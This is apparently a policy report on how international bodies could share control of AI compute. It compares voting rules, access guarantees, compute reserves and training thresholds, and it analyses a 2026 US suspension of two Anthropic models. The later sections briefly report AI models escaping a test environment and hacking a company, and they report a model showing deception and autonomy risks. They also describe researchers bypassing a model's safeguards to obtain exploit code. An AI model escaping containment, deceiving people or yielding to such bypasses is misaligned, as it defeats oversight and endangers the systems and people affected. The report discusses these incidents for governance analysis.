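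The allies' influence would then rest on their threat to leave. Belfield imagines a rival project that combined Dutch lithography machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But he doubts the threat is very credible, since the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China. Taiwan and South Korea, which have some of the most valuable chip companies, are among the allies least able to leave.

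This partnership would share costs and perhaps ownership, but not the final decision. It resembles Eurodif, where France kept the technology and ran the plant. Belfield himself compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, which placed allies in three tiers according to what they paid. A country's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how soon it got aircraft.

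The partnership would begin with one pilot cluster and one model. If that went well, it would buy the next generation of chips and repeat the process. Chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or exclusively for a time. After using the chips for training, the partnership would sell them to licensed organisations in member states. Private companies could still legally train frontier models, but they might be unable to get the hardware in time. Belfield accepts that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and that this concentration of power would need strong oversight by the US Congress and the courts.

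Belfield ranks the partnership above both a private project and a purely national one on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the alternatives are all Western. An allied project may well be more legitimate than one run by Microsoft alone, but it would still lack legitimacy in India or Brazil, which would have no seat. Belfield leaves open what the Global South would receive, but suggests that poorer countries might strike a deal, as some did when they traded access to genetic resources for a share of the benefits.

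A proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would give non-aligned states much more access to frontier models and compute. Any willing country could join, ideally including the United States and China. The organisation would gather most of the compute used to train and run frontier models at a few secure sites, and forbid AI research above a compute threshold anywhere else. Members would use the resulting models for approved purposes, and a quota system would eventually allocate compute partly by population and need.

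The IOCCR would be governed like the European Coal and Steel Community, which six Western European states founded in 1951 to place their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The Community had a strong executive, the High Authority, which could act without waiting for every government to agree. A council of national ministers could restrain it on important decisions, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. The IOCCR would likewise have a powerful executive to run the facilities, and member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms.

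The proposal would also let a minority of members, perhaps 30%, switch off a facility or impose a pause on AI progress, even if the executive and most other members objected. The 30% figure is only an illustration, and the proposal allows for a threshold above half. Penalties for members could range from losing the most advanced models to losing ordinary compute, and heavier penalties would require more votes.

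The threshold for forbidden research would fall as algorithms improved. This follows from the rule's purpose, but it would extend the organisation's monopoly year by year. A university or a middle-income state could find that it now needed permission to repeat a training run it had once carried out legally.

The IOCCR would also require the largest concession from the United States, which would hand over control of most of its frontier compute. Under the proposal, other states would apply pressure, starting with economic measures and sabotage and ending, in the extreme case, with missile strikes on data centres. The ability to launch such attacks would also be the last check on the organisation itself, but only a few states could use it, so small members would have to rely on their votes. The proposal cites the speed of the Coal and Steel Community, which went from announcement to working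 institutions in a little over two years. But its members were neighbours, and none of them dominated coal and steel as the United States dominates compute.

### Pooling compute without controlling anyone else's

Mid-sized economies could also build their own frontier project instead of trying to restrain the leaders. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed this in November 2025 for the bridge powers, which have significant AI talent and infrastructure but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. It argues that they must otherwise choose between depending on American or Chinese models and falling behind by using too little AI.

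Members would contribute money, compute, data or researchers, and their access and licensing rights might depend on the size of the contribution. The project would have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, because researchers need to work close together. Appointed leaders would run it under the members' oversight. The blueprint proposes avoiding slow consensus procedures, but it does not say how members would vote instead. Some other countries could take part as research partners without full membership.

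The compute would be affordable, at least initially. The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. It warns that these projections are unreliable and mentions that Anthropic's chief executive expected costs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If those 500,000 chips performed like H100s and could work as one cluster, they could complete a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. However, they would be spread across different sites and would also be used for other work. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took roughly twice as long to train across dispersed sites.

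The blueprint is less convincing on researchers. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This includes people born in, say, India or France who have spent their careers in California, and a partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

According to its footnotes, the plan assumes continued access to American-designed processors, which are currently required for access to frontier AI. This is the plan's most serious weakness, because the partners would still need American permission to buy chips even if they no longer depended on American models.

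Winter-Levy proposes a coalition of democracies, including the United States, that would pool their land, electricity, capital and industrial strengths to build data centres. In the financial model behind the proposal, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million during its lifetime, so a company should be willing to pay double the usual price of electricity to open a year earlier. The coalition could therefore bring more compute to allies that now have very little. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

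Pooling compute this way changes who has it, but gives the members no authority over anyone else's compute. If the bridge powers train a frontier model under strict safety rules, American and Chinese companies can carry on as before, and may speed up because they have a new competitor. The bridge powers hope that their example and ability to attract researchers will encourage better practice elsewhere. They would also have more to offer in negotiations.

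Members of a compute pool could control developers' access to compute if they were also suppliers. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, for example, could together refuse to supply a developer that ignored the partnership's safety rules. The blueprint does not propose this. Doing so would make the project more like the Secure Chips Agreement, with different countries in charge, and would invite retaliation from the United States.

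### Where China would stand

Belfield would exclude China from the joint training project because of the risk of espionage. The project could still share some information with China, such as edited risk assessments, to reassure it that the project was not preparing a surprise attack. Belfield is less firm about excluding China from the International AI Agency. Including every country that develops frontier AI would make it harder for any of them to undercut the others, but he thinks an agency of American allies is more likely because of rivalry, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fear of spying.

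O'Keefe leaves open whether Chips for Peace should admit non-democracies. The bridge-power partnership excludes both China and the United States because each can develop frontier AI on its own. Only the IOCCR and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are designed to include both countries.

Excluding China matters because it can already train large models on its own chips. A body without China could supervise frontier training only outside China. However carefully the body worded its membership rules, it would also look like an American alliance to any state that wanted to deal with both China and the United States.

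In September 2026, reports such as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* suggested that American and Chinese experts had found some common ground. The reports drew on Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which two authors give an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security. It discusses how the two states should use AI, especially in their armed forces, so it is weak evidence that either would share control of the chips.

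The governments have agreed to less. After their summit that month, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks this may be close to the most the two countries can agree on at present, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify its promises anyway, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

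Sacks's objection would apply to a promise that inspectors could not check. Joint ownership partly addresses it, because partners who work in the same facility can see how it is being used. But they would first have to trust each other enough to build it, and they would still have to look for secret facilities elsewhere.

### The designs compared

| Design | Members | Who decides | Where the compute is | Who pays | China | Outsiders |
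|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Probably American allies; five chip-producing countries are enough for the agreement | No voting rule given | With its present owners | Not specified | Probably outside | No large imports of the newest chips until certified |
| Chips for Peace | United States and democratic allies, then most states that accept the terms | No voting rule given | With its present owners | States that gain most fund the benefits; running costs unsettled | Left open | No access to high-risk AI, except on terms that members set |
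| Allied public-private partnership | United States, allies and companies | United States, after consulting | United States | Governments, companies and investors | Outside, but may receive safety information | Left for further research |
| IOCCR | All willing states | Strong executive; a large minority can call a halt | A few secure sites | Not specified | Intended member | Pressure to join |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies | Appointed leaders under state oversight; no voting rule given | A few core sites, with other compute spread among members | Members, in money or in kind | Outside, like the United States | Possible research partnerships |

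The table shows that the proposals include few details about voting. This is a serious gap for a non-aligned state, because different voting rules can give it a veto or no influence at all, even with the same members.

### One application under three rules

A hypothetical joint body has ten members: the United States, five of its allies and four non-aligned states, including India. An Indian company applies to train a model in the joint facility using 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 320,000 H100-class chips 90 days. The four non-aligned members support the application. The United States opposes it because it believes the model could carry out serious cyberattacks, and its allies are divided.

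Under unanimity, the American objection is enough to stop the training run, as any other member's would be. India could block the next American application in return. No state can be outvoted, which protects the smallest member as well as the largest. The likely results are deadlock or bargaining in which governments approve each other's projects without examining the risks closely.

The effect of unanimity also depends on what happens when members fail to agree. A single member can block a large run if every such run needs approval, but can also protect one if runs may go ahead unless the members prohibit them. Under the second rule, India could protect its company against the other nine. A treaty could therefore give every member an equal veto and still favour either caution or development.

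Suppose the body has 100 votes and weights them as the IMF does, giving every member a basic share and distributing the rest by contribution. Each of the ten members gets four basic votes. Of the remaining 60, the United States gets 31, each ally gets five and each non-aligned state gets one. That gives the United States 35 votes in total, each ally nine and each non-aligned state five.

Under a simple majority rule, the Indian application needs 51 votes. The four non-aligned states have 20, so they can outvote the United States only if four of its five allies join them, which would bring the total to 56.

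If the rule is a two-thirds majority, the application needs 67 votes. The other nine members have only 65 between them, so the United States can block any application alone, even though the treaty never mentions a veto. The four non-aligned states cannot block an American company's application alone, because the United States and its allies have 80 votes. They would have to win over two of those allies.

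Votes in proportion to compute would be more lopsided still. The Oxford blueprint gives figures from October 2025 for known AI clusters: the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries. If these eight countries voted by compute, the United States would have about 78% of the votes, China 17% and the other six less than 6% together. The United States could win alone under a three-quarters majority. At 80%, it could outvote China with the support of the other six. At 85%, China would also have a veto, but the other six together still would not. The figures are incomplete and will change, but a few percentage points in the voting rule would decide whether China could block decisions.

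A supplier veto can override the result of a vote. Suppose four allies do support India and the application passes by 56 votes to 44. The United States, having lost the vote, could still stop the training run by refusing to license the export of the chips the facility needs, even if a factory in Taiwan made them. The Netherlands could refuse to export lithography machines, but this would affect chip production years later and would not stop the Indian run.

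The supplier has less power once the chips are in place. It can refuse to replace them, which will matter when they are out of date, but it cannot stop the current run. Belfield describes two hardware features that would change this. With remote enforcement, a chip would work properly only while it kept receiving a signed permission, so whoever issued the permissions could stop a run halfway through. If that were the supplier, it would have a veto over chips it had already sold. With multiparty control, the chips would not start a frontier training run until every party had approved it electronically. Neither feature is ready for use, but a state negotiating its voting rights would also need to ask who would hold the keys used to sign these permissions and approvals.

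Under Belfield's allied partnership, the Indian company's application would probably never reach a vote, because India would not be a member and the United States would decide. In the IOCCR, the executive could approve the run, but three of the ten members could halt it if the threshold were 30% and each state counted equally. The United States and two allies could then stop the Indian company, and any three non-aligned states could stop an American one. This is the strongest position any of the designs offers non-aligned states, but it would only let them block training runs. They would still need the executive's approval to train their own models.

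A body could give members that don't supply chips more influence by counting their votes separately. For example, it could refuse an application only if a majority of the supplier states and a majority of the other members both voted against it. The United States would then have to persuade at least some of the states whose company it wanted to stop. This rule would have little effect unless the suppliers also promised in advance to license the chips for any run the body approved, as Russia promised export licences for the uranium at Angarsk.

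## How access for peaceful users could be guaranteed

The access guarantee is meant for most AI users, who will never ask a joint body to approve a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A hospital, for example, may want a model that can read scans, and a university may want to train a small model in a local language. The guarantee's value depends partly on what it covers.

### Four things a supplier can promise

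*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. Apart from money, a supplier can promise chips, data-centre time, use of a finished model, or a copy of its weights.

Chips give the user the most freedom. Their owner can train a model, adapt an existing one or run one for the public, and the supplier normally can't see which. After delivery, the supplier can only hold back replacements, repairs and software updates, so a cut-off may take years to have much effect. But Dennis and colleagues point out that a country also needs data and engineers to benefit from chips.

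Users can rent data-centre time instead of buying hardware. Some providers give customers almost direct access to the chips, so they can train a new model from scratch. Others also set up the software, which is easier for customers but gives them less choice. Dennis and colleagues consider it an advantage that providers can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud access as needed. This is also the main danger for customers, because a provider can close an account within hours. A customer can still resume a training run if it has saved a recent copy of the partly trained weights and finds other chips.

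Customers usually use a finished model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the supplier's computers and receive answers. They don't need their own AI chips, but they can't inspect the model's weights and can change its behaviour only as far as the supplier allows. The supplier can also cut off any or all customers on the day it decides to.

In practice, a supplier can't take back a copy of the weights, and a user with enough chips can keep running and adapting the model. Dennis and colleagues warn that once a capability has spread widely, nobody can restrict it if it proves dangerous. Suppliers will therefore be least willing to hand over the weights of their strongest models.

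| Promise | What the user can do | What the supplier can take back | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train, adapt and run any model that fits | Replacements, repairs, updates | Months to years |
| Data-centre time | The same, within the rented capacity | All further time | Hours |
| Use of a finished model | Ask questions and build products on the answers | All further use | Hours |
| Copy of the weights | Run and adapt one model, given chips | Later versions only | Existing copy: never |

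A supplier that can withdraw access can use the threat of withdrawal as leverage. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could offer generous access to its models, wait until another country's economy and public services depended on them, and then demand a change of policy. The leading state could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions.

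Data-centre time is the best basis for a guarantee under a two-tier arrangement, because the operator can see what the chips are doing and the customer never possesses them. But access is also easy to cut off, so the customer depends heavily on the wording of the guarantee.

### What the guarantee would have to say

Suppose a Brazilian health agency rents 320 chips from an American cloud company to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. Halfway through, the company stops the service on its government's orders. Whether the agency gets other chips in time depends on about seven clauses, some of which could be based on the fuel reserves.

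To qualify, the agency would first have to declare what it trains, stay below the compute threshold and accept the agreed checks. The fuel reserves serve states, but most users of compute are companies, universities and public bodies, so the body could register each of them separately. This would protect the agency if another Brazilian organisation broke the rules. The agency should also stay registered unless the body finds against it, since the Group of 77 objected to losing fuel over unproven accusations. Dennis and colleagues suggest that users of a shared pool might be selected by location, or by whether their work benefits poorer countries. They want the intended users to help write the criteria.

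The trigger should depend on what has happened to the user. A trigger that depends on the supplier's reasons, like the one at Angarsk, can lead to disputes about those reasons. It would be quicker to check whether a registered user has paid, has broken no rule, has been without the service for 24 hours, and can't get an equivalent elsewhere at a comparable price. This test would also cover bankruptcies and power cuts. Some users might then choose the cheapest and least reliable provider because they could fall back on the reserve, so the body could charge them extra for such claims or serve them last.

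Speed matters more for compute than for nuclear fuel. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load, which gives a committee time to meet, but an online service stops as soon as it loses its compute. One official should therefore be able to release compute within, say, 48 hours, and a committee could review the decision afterwards.

Angarsk sells at the spot price, but a rule like that is hard to apply to compute because providers' prices vary so much. In the list prices IntuitionLabs collected, an hour on one H100 costs $3.99 at Lambda, $6.16 at CoreWeave, $10.00 at Oracle and about $12.29 at Microsoft. The price clause would have to name an index and a date. The date should fall before the cut-off, because thousands of customers looking for new chips at once would drive the price up.

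Even a fair market price may be too high for users in poor countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription would take at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. A subsidy could help, but it should come from a separate fund, because if the reserve sold below the market price, users whose suppliers had not failed would have a reason to claim from it.

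The guarantee also needs a rule for shortages, since one government order can cut off all of a company's foreign customers at once. Suppose 62 users each need 320 chips for 90 days and the reserve can serve only 31 at a time. If the body divides the chips equally, each user gets about 160 and all finish after 180 days. If 31 users go first, they finish after 90 days and the others still finish after 180. Training runs should therefore queue, perhaps in an order drawn by lot. A model that hospitals consult every day can't wait, so it should come before any training run. Members would also have to decide in advance whether to favour populous states or the poorest ones, a question Dennis and colleagues leave open.

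The clause listing the grounds for refusal will be the hardest to negotiate. The body could refuse a job that exceeds the threshold, a user who rejects the checks, or a user shown by specific evidence to be misusing the supply. It could not refuse someone because of their nationality or an unrelated diplomatic dispute. But no government will promise to keep supplying a model after someone finds a way to make it carry out serious cyberattacks. An emergency clause could let the supplier suspend the dangerous function for seven days, if it showed its evidence to a confidential panel and left everything else running.

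Appeals would go to a panel with no members from the supplier's state or the user's. The clause must also specify whether supply continues until the panel rules. If supply stops, the supplier can win by delaying, because a user that has waited six months will have been forced to make other arrangements. If supply continues except in a declared emergency, the supplier has a reason to present its evidence quickly.

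### Why a compute reserve is unlike a fuel bank

The body could honour these clauses by requiring other companies to take over supply, or by keeping a reserve of chips or data-centre time. Such a reserve would be similar to the Kazakh fuel bank but much harder to maintain.

A fuel bank with no customers still has its full stock years later, but data-centre time cannot be stored. If a reserve of 10,000 chips stands idle for a year, it loses 87.6 million chip-hours and still has to pay for the building, the staff and some of the electricity.

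Chips also lose value, though recent prices make it hard to say how fast. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the median hourly list price for three groups of chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the price fell 40% for the oldest group, from $1.77 to $1.06. It rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for the middle group, which includes the H100, and from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also reports a 40% rise in H100 rental prices, which it attributes to surging demand. So an H100 rented for at least as much in 2026 as it had two years earlier.

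The H100 did lose value relative to newer chips. Its group cost 64% as much as the newest group in October 2024, but only 29% as much in November 2026. Part of this change came from more powerful chips joining the newest group during the period. Nvidia's B200, for example, reached the rental market in September 2025, according to the investor Tunguz. He found that the hourly price gap between the B200 and the older H200 shrank to $0.28 that November and later widened to $1.80, which he reads as a sign of depreciation.

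These prices reflect a shortage, and an owner can't count on another shortage. If a reserve bought its chips, it would bear the loss if rents fell. Renting them would pass most of that risk to the cloud company, but the reserve would have to renew its contracts at the current market price. In either case, the guarantee should be for an amount of computing, such as a completed run of 10²⁴ FLOP, because access to a particular chip will be worth less once developers have moved on to better ones.

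### What 10,000 chips could do

A reserve of 10,000 H100-class chips could serve about 31 users at once if each needs 320 chips for 90 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. It could serve about 125 users in a year if a new run started as soon as another finished.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 161,000 chips to finish in 90 days. The reserve would need about four years, even if it ran nothing else and all its chips worked as one cluster. The reserve can therefore protect many small users, but it can't replace a frontier developer's compute supply. This limit fits a two-tier arrangement, which sends the largest runs to jointly controlled facilities anyway.

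The cost depends on the rental price. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, which Narahari (2026) wrote for the cloud marketplace Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour and cites a market median near $3.39. The large run is included for comparison.

| Price per H100-hour | One run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 chips for a year | One run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.4 million | $175 million | $0.7 billion |
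| $3.39 | $2.4 million | $297 million | $1.2 billion |
| $12.29 | $8.5 million | $1.1 billion | $4.3 billion |

A buyer of 10,000 chips would probably pay less than the list price per chip. But even at $2 an hour per chip, one year of the reserve would cost more than the Kazakh fuel bank, whose $150 million cost includes 20 years of operation.

The body could recover much of the money by renting out the chips while nobody needed them, provided it could reclaim them at short notice. Narahari notes that interruptible capacity can cost less than $2 an hour. If the body paid $3.39 an hour and resold the time at $2, the reserve would cost about $120 million a year instead of nearly $300 million. The temporary customers would have to be able to tolerate interruptions, such as researchers running experiments they can restart.

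The reserve could also run finished models. If one copy of a frontier model needs a few dozen chips, 10,000 chips could run a few hundred copies. This would help users who had lost access to a company's computers, if the reserve legally held the weights of a suitable model.

Small training runs don't need all the chips in one place, so the body could spread them over five countries. Each site would have 2,000 chips, enough for six runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and no host could withhold more than a fifth of the reserve. But if all the chips were American, the US government could still refuse to replace them.

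### The suspension of June 2026

The clauses can be tested on a real case in which the American government cut off access to two finished models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

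Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Amazon's cloud business said the same evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). Anthropic's older models remained available.

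Accounts of the reason for the order differ partly because its legal ground differed from the event that prompted it. Freifeld, who reported for Reuters on a copy of the letter, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. But the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

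Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, a result in which it had an obvious interest. It also says that government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Users regained access in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption extended to their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but it didn't cover Fable 5. Accascina, a former UN official, says roughly a hundred institutions were approved, all American. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide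 the next day.

The date when foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5 is less clear. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that Europe gained access on 2 June and that the United States restored it on 1 July. Anthropic released the model a week after the first of those dates. On 1 July Anthropic posted that access to both models was restored, but in a longer announcement the day before, it said it was still working with the government on access for more American and international partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also described European participation as unclear. The end of the licence requirement therefore doesn't prove that every European partner had the model back.

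The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The Commerce Department can tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for particular exports. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who sends a question to a hosted model never receives its weights or source code, so may not have received an export. Mayer Brown adds that the department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress.

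### Which clauses would have helped

A European cybersecurity agency that used Mythos 5 would probably have qualified for a guarantee, but a trigger based on Washington's motive would have been difficult to apply. Washington could have described its order as a measure against foreign military intelligence or as a response to a security flaw. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that an observer could also suspect personal animosity, because the Pentagon had been in open dispute with Anthropic since March. A committee is unlikely to have settled this in the 18 days that the controls lasted, whereas a factual trigger would have applied after 24 hours.

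The clause that continues supply during an appeal, combined with a short list of permitted refusals, is the most likely to have kept users supplied. The order applied to nearly every foreigner and relied on no evidence against particular users. Under the emergency clause, the government could still have demanded that Anthropic block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic eventually did this with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model. But Anthropic trained the classifier over the following two weeks, and a cruder restriction on the first evening might have blocked a lot of legitimate security work.

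The United States itself would have had to accept these clauses and promise in advance to license supply to registered users. A contract between Anthropic and a European agency would not have been enough, because a company can't lawfully carry out a contract that its government has forbidden. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied that evening.

It is hard to see who could have enforced such a promise. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in an American court on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority, but the government lifted the controls a week later. A guarantee in American law would give such a customer a stronger case, and a judge could suspend an order within days. But Congress could later change the law, as India learned at Tarapur, where a 1978 law overrode a 1963 supply agreement.

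An international tribunal could order the United States to pay compensation, but it couldn't switch the model back on. Other supplier states could retaliate, for example by delaying exports of lithography machines, but that would be too slow to help a user who needed the model that week.

Rasser proposes an American agency with legal powers to review the security of AI models and impose proportionate remedies, and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. This might have prevented an order as broad as the one in June. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). But an American agency would still answer to the American government, and non-aligned states would gain little from a procedure designed for allies.

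Without a way to compel the US government, users would have needed a substitute model outside its control. A compute reserve alone would not have provided one, because it supplies only chips. Other American developers were not a safe alternative either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

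The body could keep a copy of Mythos 5's weights abroad and run it on the reserve. But the United States would have to let the weights leave, and it is unlikely to do so for a model whose misuse it fears. It might agree to deposit an older model. The reserve could also run models whose weights are already public. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open models, was among the models that reproduced the findings in the Amazon report. That suggests an open model could replace Fable 5 for some routine security work, though not for the tasks that made Mythos 5 valuable.

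A guarantee of data-centre time would be easier to honour than a guarantee of access to the best model. If the Brazilian agency loses 320 American chips, it can continue its run on 320 similar chips in another country, provided it has its data and a saved copy of the weights. A user who loses access to the best model may find that no other supplier has anything as good.

### Whether access is enough

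Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who write from a Swedish perspective, think access would not solve the more serious problem. They accept that dependence on a foreign government is dangerous, but argue that "access is not safety" because a customer has no influence over how a developer trains and tests its models. They cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Mythos 5 also behaved alarmingly during cyber testing. The UK's AI Security Institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

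A perfect guarantee of access would have given Europe this same model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want governments to influence which behaviors training rewards, how developers test their models and how fast they proceed, and they propose a partnership of bridge powers to achieve this.

One reply is that most users need access to AI more than a vote on how its training is governed. Dennis and colleagues think that most people will almost certainly not have to build their own systems to benefit from AI. They also found that even moderate use of a leading model through an API would cost about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, although prices were falling fast. Dependable access to an affordable model would matter more to a clinic in Ethiopia than a seat on a committee that supervises training.

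The partnership would also give its members less influence than the slogan suggests. Sweden would have a say in how the partnership trained its own models, but not in what OpenAI or Anthropic did, so it would still be exposed to incidents like the one in July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that a partnership is not automatically more cautious than a private company. They also say that Europe has about a tenth as much operational AI compute as the United States, so the partnership's members would probably depend on foreign models for years.

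Users can't leave every safety decision to the supplier, because those decisions also affect supply. Washington withdrew Fable 5 after a dispute over whether its safeguards were good enough, and foreign users had no say in that judgement. They wouldn't need a vote on how Anthropic trains its models if they had a seat on the panel that reviews emergency suspensions.

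## How restricted training would be defined and detected

An access guarantee is safe to give only if inspectors can tell ordinary work from restricted training without relying on the user's word. Negotiators of a nuclear test ban had a similar problem in early 1963. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments abroad could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors might need to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The treaty that both governments signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them, but not underground. A compute agreement would probably also restrict the training that outsiders can check, even if that is not quite the training that worries them most.

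### Why "peaceful" is not enough

A promise to use AI peacefully gives inspectors nothing to measure. Klyman and Piliero's point about drugs and nerve agents has some experimental support. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note that when drug researchers had their software search for poisons instead of medicines, it found 40,000 potential toxins, including the nerve agent VX. Before that search, an inspector would have seen an ordinary drug-discovery project on the same computers.

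Defining the harm more exactly only partly helps. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* calls for any threshold for government action to be clear and objective, because officials could abuse a vague one. It cites a draft bill from Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as a material contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. A court could apply this definition after a disaster, but an inspector in a data centre can't tell whether a half-trained model will contribute to harm on that scale.

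### Compute, cluster size and capability

The most common alternative is a threshold on total training compute. Belfield concedes that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even releasing it. Compute is a proxy that a regulator can calculate from the developer's plans before the run starts. A compute threshold also spares small developers, who can show that they lack the chips to come near it.

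A limit on cluster size applies however the owner uses the hardware. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second and fast internal links. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. This kind of limit gives the earliest warning because inspectors can count chips before training starts. But it may also cover clusters that only run a popular chatbot, and a developer can avoid it by dividing a training run among several smaller sites.

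Capability is closest to what governments care about. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would compare models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

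Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is easy to measure and hard to dispute, provided everyone uses the same secret test text and adjusts for how each model divides text into tokens. But it provides little evidence of whether a model can hack into a bank. Tests of specific dangers are more relevant but less conclusive, since a model that fails one may pass it with better instructions or tools. Any capability test also requires a model that is at least partly trained, and by then its weights could be stolen.

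Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that independent assessors test all models above a compute threshold and that governments be able to block those with unacceptable risks. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, lists these risks as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. In a multinational scheme, though, whoever writes and marks the tests would have a lot of discretion. A non-aligned state could dispute a FLOP count with simple arithmetic, but it would need its own experts to dispute a finding about loss of control.

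### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Signed in March 2026, takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | History: issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
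| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ operations, for exports of unpublished model weights | History: issued January 2025, abandoned that May before most duties applied |

Belfield reports that a draft Chinese AI law included a compute threshold, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's current system as mandatory registration and testing of models, combined with technical standards. The United States and China, the two countries with the most compute, therefore have no common compute threshold to start from.

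The American state laws also use their threshold only to require disclosure. Just Security notes that both make developers disclose what their models can do, but neither lets regulators halt a release or demand substantive safety measures. If 10²⁶ is the wrong number, a Californian company has to make unnecessary disclosures. In a two-tier arrangement, the same mistake could forbid a useful model or let a dangerous one through. Countries that copy the number should account for this difference. They may well copy it, because Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing its law to affect AI governance around the world.

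### What a fixed number misses

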